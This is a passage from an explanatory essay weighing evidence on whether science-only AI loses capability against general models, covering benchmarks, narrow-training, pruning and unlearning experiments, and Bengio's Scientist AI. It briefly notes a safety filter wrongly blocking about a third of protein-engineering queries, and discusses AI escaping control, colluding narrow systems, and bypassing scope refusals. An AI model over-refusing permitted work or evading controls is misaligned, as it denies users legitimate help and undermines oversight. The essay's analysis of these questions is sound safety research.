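The best general models scored about twice as high as the best astronomy model. At 70 billion parameters, however, astronomy training raised the score by about seven points, from 26.0% for Llama to 33.3% for AstroSage. At 8 billion parameters, the result depends on which general model is used for comparison. AstroSage 8B easily beat Llama 3.1 8B, but that model got almost nothing right, apparently because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Both small astronomy models did slightly worse than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had been.

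GPT-OSS 20B, a general reasoning model, matched AstroSage 70B with less than a third of the parameters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, GPT-OSS 20B led by 49% to 36%. AstroSage's greater size and astronomy training did not make up for whatever GPT-OSS had gained from its training in reasoning. Lama and colleagues point out that the astronomy models were not built from the strongest current general models, so the study doesn't show how well a specialist built from one of those would do.

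### Two models trained on the same biology data

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares its model with a much smaller specialist trained on the same biological data. The specialist comes from *Biology-Instructions* (2024), which introduced a collection of questions about DNA, RNA and protein sequences and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with 8 billion parameters. Intern-S1-Pro also learned from a wide range of general and scientific material. The scores are averages over 21 tasks.

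| Model | Parameters | Trained on this data? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | not known | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | not known | 12.0 |
| Biology specialist | 8 billion | yes | 39.2 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 1 trillion | yes | 52.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter specialist scored 27 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini is a far stronger model in general. Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion parameters and broader training, scored 13 points higher than the specialist. On these tasks, relevant training data mattered about twice as much as all the differences between the specialist and Intern-S1-Pro combined.

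The largest gap was in predicting how brightly variants of a protein glow, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. That low score suggests the specialist had barely learned the task. Without this task, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead falls from 13 points to 10. The specialist was ahead on four tasks, including classifying types of RNA that do not code for proteins, where it led by 63.1 to 34.5.

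Intern-S1-Pro's developers conclude that a large generalist with joint training can outperform a specialist at the specialist's tasks, and they attribute this to both its size and its stronger general reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Intern-S1-Pro has 125 times as many parameters as the specialist, although it uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Its developers had also rewritten the biology data in more fluent language. The specialist had broad pre-training too, because it started as a Llama model. A comparison with a trillion-parameter model trained only on science would have been much more informative.

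People also disagree about whether Intern-S1-Pro is a general or a specialist model. Han and colleagues count it among the science-tuned models that lost to general ones, whereas its developers present it as a generalist that beat a specialist. Both descriptions are reasonable, since its training was broad but included a large amount of extra science. A tally of wins and losses would therefore count the same model's loss in one test against specialisation and its win in another in favour of breadth.

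### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has several subtasks, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system specialised for this contest with a later general model. The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from OpenAI's o1. The company gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and a contest strategy that people had designed:

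1. The system splits each problem into its subtasks, and the model writes 10,000 solutions to each one.
2. The model writes programs that generate random test inputs. The system then groups together the solutions that give identical outputs on all of them.
3. The system ranks the groups with a learned measure of quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submits solutions from the best groups, beginning with the hardest subtasks, and uses the results to rule out other candidates.

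OpenAI measured the effect of each addition in simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming website that rates its competitors.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with its full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, with 134 from the extra training and 407 from the strategy. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points, while a random choice from its solutions would have averaged 156.

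OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, did much better without a hand-made contest strategy. OpenAI tested it after the event on the same six problems, which were newer than its training data. For each problem, the team generated about 1,000 solutions and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold threshold of about 360. It had learned during reinforcement learning to do some of the checking itself. On some problems, it wrote a simple, slow program to check the outputs of a faster one.

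This result fits the "bitter lesson" that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew in a 2019 essay from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge brought quick progress in these fields, but general methods based on search and learning later did better as computing power became cheaper. In OpenAI's comparison, the grouping and ranking rules are the human knowledge, and the extra reinforcement learning is the general method.

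Sutton's bitter lesson is about methods and does not imply that a system needs broad data. AlphaZero, one of the best examples of the lesson, learned chess and Go through search and practice against itself, without any human games, but each trained network could play only one game. Developers of a science-only AI could also follow the lesson by applying general learning methods and a great deal of computing power to science.

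Both o1-ioi and o3 began as general models, so comparing them does not test the effect of broad training either. o3 had more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says in the same work that it trained o3 with significantly more computing power than o1. The comparison suggests that training a general model further helped more than adding a clever strategy to a weaker one.

### Specialising a small model and a large one

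Specialised models became competitive again in the same contest. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) began with two of NVIDIA's general models, Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion). They collected 22,000 contest problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions. They fine-tuned both models on these solutions and also trained Nano with reinforcement learning.

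The table gives average scores on the 2025 IOI problems, out of 600. The middle columns are for one solution per problem.

| Model | Before specialisation | After specialisation | Specialised, with feedback from 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra | 273 | 304 | 502 |

After specialisation, Nano scored higher than the original Ultra, which has 18 times as many parameters. Specialised training can therefore make up for a large difference in size. Ultra gained only 31 points from specialisation, compared with 161 for Nano, but it had less extra training and had already learned more.

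Of the 161 points Nano gained, 150 came from fine-tuning on worked solutions by DeepSeek, a general model. When Ficek and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the original Nano without those solutions, its score rose by only about 19 points in 30 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scored about 332 points with one solution per problem, and GLM 5.2, another general model, scored about 396. The specialised models did well for their starting point, but both general models scored higher on a single attempt.

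The last column of the table shows the effect of a scaffold called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold picks and submits ten that differ from one another. The model then receives the scores on each subtask, along with some earlier solutions, before it tries again. Nano gained 108 points between the first round and the fifth, and Ultra gained 158.

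Kung and colleagues attributed Gemini's better use of Lean's error messages, compared with Goedel-Prover-V2, to skills that general models already have. In these figures, however, the larger Ultra made better use of feedback than Nano, although both had similar special training. Gemini's greater size could therefore have produced part of its advantage in Lean. Nano's large gain also shows that a small specialised model can learn from feedback. Its training had prepared it to do this by including examples of revised solutions.

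Ficek and colleagues then adapted Ultra further for the 2026 IOI and ran it before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but the team kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access. GenCorrect is a hand-made strategy, so such strategies evidently remained useful after o3. A strong general model, special training and a designed search procedure worked well together.

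### One model for all fields or one for each?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used the same starting model throughout. They invited scientists to rate AI-generated research ideas based on the scientists' own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings. They trained Qwen3-14B, a general model, to predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher.

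One version of the model was trained on all four fields in the study, and four others were trained on one field each. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the accuracy of the version trained on all fields, then the accuracy of the version trained only on that row's field. Guessing would score 50%.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.1 / 68.6 | 56.7 / 62.1 | 64.2 / 67.2 |
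| Social science | 62.8 / 64.3 | 62.2 / 62.2 | 63.6 / 66.8 |
| Medicine | 62.2 / 66.5 | 66.0 / 59.6 | 68.5 / 65.5 |
| Chemistry | 62.8 / 60.0 | 59.1 / 47.6 | 67.7 / 62.0 |

In biology, training on one field worked better than training on several. It made a smaller difference in social science, worked worse in chemistry and had mixed results in medicine. Bao and colleagues attribute these differences to the amount of data. A model can learn one field's standards if it has plenty of ratings, but otherwise it does better by also learning how scientists in other fields judge ideas.

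This explanation fits biology, which supplied 68% of the preprints in the study, and chemistry, which supplied 3%. It fits medicine and social science less well, because the single-field model was more consistently useful in social science, which supplied 9%, than in medicine, which supplied 20%. Perhaps social scientists' standards differ more from everyone else's, so ratings from other fields are less helpful there. Bao and colleagues did find that social scientists were more willing than biologists and medical researchers to adopt ideas that seemed unlikely to be true.

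This experiment is better controlled than the others because all the versions have the same size and starting point. But it is limited evidence about a science-only AI, because every version kept Qwen's broad pre-training and the models predicted scientists' opinions instead of solving scientific problems. The extra breadth also came mostly from other sciences, which a science-only AI could study too. The chemistry results are therefore a reason not to confine an AI to a single science with little data, but they do not show that it would need non-scientific text such as news articles or novels.

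### Do skills carry over between fields?

The most direct argument for broad training is that different fields require some of the same skills. Someone debugging a program must follow a chain of steps, find where it goes wrong and repair it without breaking the rest. Checking a long proof requires much the same skills. A model trained on both tasks may become better at each than a model of the same size trained on only one.

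The best way to test this is to change the mixture of training data and keep everything else the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a small experiment of this kind in 2024 while developing its DeepSeekMath models. It trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on code and another on general text, then trained both on mathematics. The copy trained on code did better on mathematical problems, but only by about one to three percentage points. This supports a modest benefit from code. Because both copies had already had general pre-training, the experiment doesn't show what a model would lose if it had never been trained on ordinary text.

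Training carries over between closely related tasks. Ficek and colleagues kept the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest problems out of Nano's training, yet its success rate on them rose from 16.9% to 51.0%. But the training set contained thousands of similar contest problems, so this is much weaker evidence for transfer between distant subjects, such as history and chemistry.

Mixing subjects can also do harm. *Intern-S1-Pro* warns that combining scientific and general data directly can confuse a model's reasoning, because scientific data such as a table of molecular properties looks very different from general text such as a news story. The team rewrote database entries as ordinary sentences and varied the wording of the questions. They also put a different instruction at the start of each kind of example so that the model would treat scientific and general material separately.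 In the protein experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, adding structure prediction lowered the model's accuracy on general questions. Larger models may have more capacity for many subjects. Broad training might therefore help only in a sufficiently large model, which would make the effects of breadth and size hard to separate even in principle.

The evidence for shared skills is strongest for subjects that a science-only AI would probably be allowed to learn. Hubinger's STEM AI, for example, could include programming. If most of the benefit comes from code, mathematics and other sciences, such a system could keep most of it. It would lose more if scientific reasoning also depends on skills that models learn mainly from ordinary writing about people and everyday life. None of these experiments removed that writing from a model's training.

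## What does a model lose when it is deliberately confined to one field?

Researchers who removed one subject from a broad training set found no measurable loss in the model's unrelated abilities. But models trained only on mathematics or programming scored 9 to 21 percentage points lower in their own field than models of the same size with broad training. All the models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading general-purpose ones.

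### Four ways to confine a model

| Route | What the developer does | How much broad training the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Field-only training | Trains a new model on material from one field | None |
| Data filtering | Removes chosen subjects from a broad training set | Nearly all of it |
| Removal after training | Cuts out or suppresses skills in a finished general model | All of it, before the removal |
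| Limits on use | Has a general model refuse requests outside its field | All of it |

The safety of Hubinger's STEM AI plan depends on the model never learning much about people, so the model would have to be trained only on scientific and technical material, or on broader data filtered so heavily that the effect is the same.

The mildest restriction limits which questions a model will answer. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compares methods for making a general model answer questions on its assigned topic and refuse all others. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the training examples covered many kinds of irrelevant request. Because the model keeps its knowledge, the main loss within the field comes from requests that it refuses by mistake, and anyone who gets past the refusals can use it as a fully general model. Mistaken refusals could be frequent, as they were when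 Claude's safety filter, which has a different purpose, blocked about a third of Seo and colleagues' protein-engineering queries.

### A hard skill that builds on easier ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked when a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. They used an artificial task based on parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, the parity of 1011 is 1.

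Each input in the main experiment has 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stands for a fixed group of four task bits, and no two groups overlap. When only one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16 bits in their groups. The network has to learn the groups from examples.

The 16-bit problem is very hard to learn directly. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time, so training gives no signal that the network is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The problem is much easier for a network that has already learned the four small groups. If their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the total number of ones is odd, so the answer is 1.

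Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of four easy skills and one hard one. Only one example in five involved the hard skill, yet 27 of the networks learned it within two billion examples, most within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the hard skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The number of hidden layers also mattered. With one instead of two, only 19 of the 40 networks with mixed training succeeded, and those took longer. This fits the idea that a network computes the small parities in one layer and combines them in the next.

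The experiment shows that narrow training can fail completely where broader training succeeds. But all four easy skills were components of the hard one, so the result is not evidence that practice on unrelated material helps. A physics model needs algebra, for example, but a developer could include it in a science-only training set. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and note that self-driving cars work well without training on a broad collection of text.

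### Cutting skills out of a trained model

If a model needs breadth while it learns, a developer could train it on many fields and remove the unwanted skills afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, because the developer could prune, or delete, the neurons for everything outside the field.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity skills. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family and briefly retrained the network on that family to restore its performance. In many networks, some ability in the other family survived even after they had pruned as far as they could. The two families shared neurons, but how much they shared varied considerably between networks.

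They had more success when they first trained the network to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer neurons. This training minimises

error on the wanted skill + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights)

where the sum Σ runs over all the neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron whose only weights are 3 and 4 adds 5λ. The pressure to shrink a neuron's weights does not fade as they get smaller, so neurons that contribute little go all the way to zero. After this treatment, the researchers could prune the example network much further, and could not recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

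Language models were harder to divide up. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. They compared deleting the parts that seemed to matter least for Python with deleting parts at random, and after moderate retraining the two versions did equally well. The method evidently did not find a set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

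Pruning was still a good way to make a small specialist. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned model predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or by distillation, in which a small new network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large general model assigns to each possible next token. However, the data count excludes Llama's own pre-training. The comparison therefore shows that a finished general model is an efficient starting point for a specialist, not that broad training is the most efficient way to learn Python. Michaud and colleagues also did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, so nobody knows how narrow they had become.

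Unlearning methods adjust a model's weights to suppress particular knowledge. According to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, current methods fail after a few steps of further training meant to recover the knowledge. Even harmless training can undo them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of unwanted topics. It had only minor effects on general ability but quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. They avoided another method because earlier tests found it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

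Distillation may make unlearning more durable. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues, who suppressed a skill in a general model and then trained a fresh network to imitate the altered model. The new network performed about as well as one trained only on acceptable data. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work used models of at most 500 million parameters.

If a developer trained a science AI broadly and then removed its unrelated abilities, it would keep whatever the broad training had contributed to its science, provided the removal did not damage it. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model's ability consists of many separate mechanisms for particular tasks, a developer should in principle be able to transfer the scientific ones to a smaller model. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow AI as strong as a general one may be much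 harder to make. Their results do not show which is right, because a skill can be spread over many neurons and still be a distinct mechanism.

### Removing one subject from the training data

Data filtering leaves unwanted knowledge out of training, so it doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on a full training set and others on a version without text about one sensitive area of biology. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once.

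The researchers tested general ability with exam questions on 53 non-biology subjects, including law, history and mathematics. They also tested everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation of a story. They observed no loss of ability outside biology. But they had not tried to make these models competitive with the best of their size, and a weak model may have little advanced ability to lose.

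Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest of these models did about as well as guessing on medical exams, but showed no noticeable loss on questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

Rathi and Radford did find some damage to neighbouring fields when they measured more finely. They compared two filters for training data, using models with 521 million parameters. One filter removed whole documents, and the other removed only the medical words and passages within them. When both filters left the models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained without the whole documents were worse at predicting biology papers. Medical documents often contain useful biology too, so removing them whole discards some of what the developer wanted to keep.

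These studies removed one subject from the training data, which is a far milder restriction than keeping only one, so they do not show that a science-only AI would lose little. Removing 9% of the documents leaves 91%, whereas keeping only science would remove 90% if scientific text made up a tenth of the training set.

The difference between removing one subject and keeping only one is more than a matter of quantity, because many subjects can give practice in the same skill. If 20 subjects do so, removing one leaves 19 sources of practice, while keeping only one leaves a single source. In the parity task, an extreme example, networks trained only on the hard skill could not learn anything, whereas removing that skill from the mixture would have left all the examples needed for the four easy ones. So even if removing any one of several subjects does no harm, removing them all at once might.

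### Models trained on one field from the start

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report the closest available test of field-only training. They used Qwen2.5, a family of general models, in sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each size, they took the base model, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and made an untrained copy with random weights. They then trained both on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in mathematics, and repeated the experiment with programming.

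They also trained an intermediate version, first on 10 billion tokens of general web text and then on the solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems each version solved in one attempt. "None", "short" and "full" describe the amount of general pre-training.

| Parameters | Maths contests: none | short | full | Programming: none | short | full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
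| 3 billion | 24.9 | 30.1 | 45.9 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| 14 billion | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

Models with no general pre-training did surprisingly well. One of the contest problems asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. The 14-billion-parameter model rewrote 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, which shows that b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that fit are 21 and 49, and the model correctly gave their sum, 70. It wrote its solution in readable English, which it had learned entirely from solutions to mathematics problems.

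Full pre-training still gave a clear advantage. In the mathematics contests, the smallest model with full pre-training beat the largest model without it, by 38.8% to 29.0%. On MATH-500, an easier set of school problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% without pre-training and 92.5% with it.

The gap is an uncertain measure of what breadth contributes. Full pre-training gave the other models about 180 times as much text in total, presumably including a great deal of mathematics and code, so some of their advantage may come from more training rather than from breadth. But two general reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-QwQ, generated the solutions used to train every version. The field-only models therefore benefited indirectly from broad training, and might have done worse with solutions from people or from another narrow model.

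A small amount of general text recovered much of the loss. At 14 billion parameters, the short pre-training on less than a thousandth of the usual text closed 84% of the gap in the mathematics contests and 31% of the gap in programming. Hassid and colleagues suspect that it helped by giving the network better starting weights and some basic language, since the text contained no material chosen for mathematics or programming. It did not help everywhere, and the smallest models did worse with it. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) similarly reports that a shared phase of general training, followed by separate training for each field, used data more efficiently than training on the full mixture throughout.

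The models trained only on mathematics or only on programming scored almost zero on the other subject, but so did the versions with full pre-training. Before its training in programming, the 14-billion-parameter base model solved 56.5% of the MATH-500 problems when graders accepted answers in any format. Afterwards it scored 0.1%, although part of that fall may come from stricter format rules. Narrow training can evidently suppress or hide most of what a model learned from earlier broad training.

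On olympiad geometry, a model lost no measurable performance by training on geometry alone. Chervonyi and colleagues compared two models with 3.3 billion parameters. One trained only on AlphaGeometry 2's synthetic problems, and the other was a Gemini model with earlier mathematical training that they trained further on the same problems. The Gemini model started ahead, but the other had caught up after 200 billion tokens. A program can generate as many geometry problems as developers want, and AlphaGeometry 2's symbolic engine does much of the reasoning. Few scientific fields have either advantage. The Gemini model's earlier training was also in mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of training on broad text.

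Older models also suggest that narrow data can be efficient. According to *OpenWebMath* (2023), models trained on mathematical web pages did better at mathematics than models trained on 20 times as much general text. In *BioMedLM* (2024), Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters entirely on biomedical papers and abstracts. After fine-tuning, it scored 57.3% on a set of medical entrance-exam questions, a result they describe as competitive with much larger models. When the total amount of text is small, relevant text is more useful than the same amount of general text, but developers of the leading general models have enough computing power to train on both.

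No known controlled comparison uses models with more than 14 billion parameters. Galactica was much larger, but Meta's comparison of it with GPT-3 was not controlled. Hassid and colleagues also chose fields that require little knowledge of the world. There is no comparable test for chemistry, biology or physics, so it is unknown how much performance a large science-only AI would lose on scientific tasks.

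### What would a science-only corpus lack?

A model trained only on science would still learn ordinary language, since scientific papers are mostly prose. The English in Hassid and colleagues' mathematics solutions was enough for a model to explain its reasoning. But a model might need training on more varied language to understand a laboratory's informal notes or an unusual request.

Research papers contain few instructions. Gupta (2026) trained a small model with 1.36 billion parameters on scientific and mathematical text, mostly papers in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. It became good at predicting such text but did not follow instructions or hold a conversation. Gupta planned to fix this by adding about a tenth as much text again, made up of technical questions and answers, worked problems and sample conversations. Filling the gap therefore seems to take little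 extra text, but sample conversations also show a model how people talk to one another, which a strict version of STEM AI would exclude.

Research papers may also be poor training material for problem-solving. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that training on research preprints did not notably improve results on any of its mathematics tests, whereas training on mathematical web pages was very useful. A paper usually presents a finished result for experts, while a forum thread or lesson more often spells out the steps and may include a wrong attempt and its correction. Hassid and colleagues took their problems from an online forum for mathematics students. The best scientific training material may therefore include many explanations that people wrote for each other.

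A science-only corpus would also be smaller. Gupta uses a common rule of thumb that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. By this rule, the 52 billion tokens in Gupta's collection would suit a model with 2.6 billion parameters, while a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens. Gupta's collection covers only a few subjects, and all of science would provide much more text, but a large model might still have to be trained on the same text many times.

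General text can make this repetition less harmful. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, describes experiments with 300 million tokens of text from each of three fields, including chemistry and mathematical proofs. A model that went through general pre-training and then trained only on the specialist text began to memorise it instead of learning from it after about five passes. When the same text made up 5% of a general mixture, the model could train on it 33 times and still benefit. With such mixing, a one-billion-parameter model outperformed a three-billion-parameter one at predicting proofs. The general text helped even though it had no particular connection with the field. Text from other sciences might work just as well, but the experiments did not test this.

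The most serious omission would be the study of people. Medicine, psychology and economics are partly or wholly about human beings, and even an engineer designing a control panel has to predict how operators will misread it. A developer can't leave these subjects out without giving up part of science, but including them teaches the model much of what the restriction was meant to keep it from learning.

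Removing every trace of people from the training data would be difficult, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from a training set of English documents because a few of them contained stray French phrases. Scientific writing similarly contains many traces of people, since its authors thank colleagues, criticise rivals and try to persuade reviewers.

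## How strong is the argument from these cases against domain-restricted AI?

The victories of general models over specialist systems are only weak evidence that an AI confined to science would be worse at science. The argument from those victories to that conclusion needs four premises:

1. General models now match or beat specialist systems in the specialists' own fields.
2. The specialists lost because they were narrow.
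3. A domain-restricted AI would be narrow in the same way.
4. The resulting loss would be large enough to matter.

General models outperform specialist systems at most work in words, formulas and code, which supports the argument against domain-restricted AI. The argument is much weaker on why general models do better, and on how closely the specialist systems they outperform resemble a domain-restricted AI.

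### Do general models win in the specialists' own fields?

Specialist systems still lead at predicting protein structures, calculating the forces between atoms, forecasting the weather and identifying obscure molecules from their mass spectra. Defenders of domain restriction could reasonably cite them as proof that an AI can excel at a scientific task without broad training.

But each of these specialist systems does one kind of calculation, and a science-only AI would have to do much more. Hubinger gives protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of scientific problems that could bring huge economic gains if solved. AlphaFold made great progress on protein folding without any training on general text. Developing nanotechnology would be a long research project that involves reading papers, planning experiments and writing programs, and general models are strongest at that kind of work.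 A science-only AI could also run AlphaFold as a tool, just as a general model can, so AlphaFold's success gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Did the specialists lose because they were narrow?

Many of the specialists were smaller or older than the models that beat them. Most of the specialist language models also had broad pre-training, so a lack of it cannot explain why they lost, unless their specialist training erased much of what they had learned from it.

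Critics of domain restriction could reply that a model's size and funding depend on how broad its market is. A company can sell a general model to lawyers, programmers and chemists, and spread the cost of training over all of them. To recover $1 billion in training costs, it would need $10 from each of 100 million general users, but $1,000 from each of a million scientists. A science-only AI might therefore be smaller and older than its rivals even if broad training did not improve its scientific ability.

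This is a good point, but it shifts the argument from learning to funding. A government could remove the disadvantage by paying for a large science-only AI. The reply gives no reason to think this AI would do worse than a general one with the same budget. The experiments with models trained only on mathematics or programming are better evidence that breadth helps, although the broadly trained models in those experiments were also trained on far more text.

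### Would a domain-restricted AI be narrow in the same way?

A strict science-only AI would not be trained on general text at any stage. Most of the specialists that lost to general-purpose models had some general text in their training, so their results could understate how much performance such an AI would lose.

A model trained on all of mathematics, programming and the natural sciences would be much broader than Goedel-Prover-V2, which specialised in writing Lean proofs and made poor use of error messages. Its training data would include many examples of people finding and fixing mistakes, so it might learn to revise its work as well as a general model does.

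A science-only AI differs from the losing specialists in two ways, one that helps it and one that hurts it, and the contests do not show which matters more. Meta's Galactica is a closer match, but its early success at recalling equations is weak evidence that it can do research.

### Would the loss be large enough to matter?

Researchers who filtered one subject out of the training data found no measurable loss in unrelated fields. A developer might accept a small loss in return for safety, but small losses add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 98%, that falls to about 13%. The difference matters less where a program such as Lean can catch mistakes as they happen, and more in experimental work, where an error may not show up for weeks.

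How large a loss a developer can tolerate also depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. If domain restriction caused a four-month delay, a developer with a six-month lead would stay ahead, but a three-month lead would be lost. A rule that binds all developers would remove most of this problem, leaving only slower science. None of the contests between general models and specialists provides an estimate of the delay.

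### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very general abilities could come from a large collection of AI services instead of a single autonomous agent. Each service would perform a task, and some would develop new services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers already works a little like this, with separate components for vision, planning and speech.

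Drexler holds that such a collection, taken as a whole, need not be less efficient or less general than a single agent. He does not claim that restricting a component has no drawbacks, and he describes the components as "not necessarily narrow". He accepts that tight limits on what a component knows could make it safer, but his main point is that a developer can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge.

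Drexler's example is machine translation. A good translator has to know about sport, politics, chemistry and people's motives, because any of these may come up in a text. But the system only takes in one text and puts out another. Drexler also expects a component that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from components trained on mathematics. He would therefore divide up the training in whatever way works best, not in order to keep knowledge out. His report supports broad training more than it supports domain restriction.

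Drexler mentions the criticism that his model could be expensive because it requires developing so many different systems. General language models have made this criticism stronger, since one model can now translate, summarise and write programs. These models also fit his account of translation, because a model with very broad knowledge can still do a limited job.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads a project that restricts an AI's goals and actions but not the subjects it covers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world to escape human control. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals in it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the plan as limiting goals and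 actions while pursuing intelligence.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the central component, a predictor that takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. LawZero is the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop the idea. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the predictor might output 0.05. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals:

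- The developers sort the training data into established facts and things that people have said. A contested claim enters the data only as the fact that a certain person made it in a certain context, so the predictor has no reason to imitate the speaker.
- The training score never depends on what happens in the world as a result of a prediction. A forecaster who is also a footballer could make his forecast of defeat come true by playing badly, and this rule removes any reward for doing the equivalent.

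Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to explain human behaviour, including deception, without copying it, which would require extensive information about people. Its safeguard requires this information too. Suppose someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing this, the system estimates how much the release would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too high. A model limited to chemistry could assess the procedure but not what the person might do with it.

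Bengio and colleagues want the same kind of system to check the actions of other AIs, and they say it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They discuss narrow AI separately, as a way of reducing an AI's cognitive ability, which is close to the opposite of claiming that narrowing an AI barely reduces its ability. They suggest that narrow systems for driving or medicine might be safe enough because of that reduction, though several such systems could still collude.

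The contests between general models and specialists are not evidence about whether an AI works well without goals. That restriction has its own drawbacks. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people are demanding and building agents with goals, and proposed the predictor as a short-term safeguard for them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio (2026) adds that the predictor's safety guarantees do not stop anyone from using it as part of an agent.

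### Tool AI

Advocates of "tool AI" want powerful systems that stay under human control, and oppose building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any task people can. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a speech by Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and said that tool AI could still bring an inspiring future. Tegmark also co-wrote the paper on the parity experiments, in which narrow training failed completely, so he knows that narrow systems can be hard to make.

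The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out the position at greater length in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He opposes systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He would allow systems with only one or two of these, but wants great care with those that have two. He would accept a narrow, very capable program such as AlphaGo, and also a general model that only answers questions.

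In "Engineering the future", the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on tool AI, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by not building superintelligence. This is the closest any of these authors comes to saying that restriction has little downside, but he is talking about the benefits to society, not a model's ability within a field. He expects human experts to supply what the tools lack. He argues that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because human nuclear physicists could use better tools.

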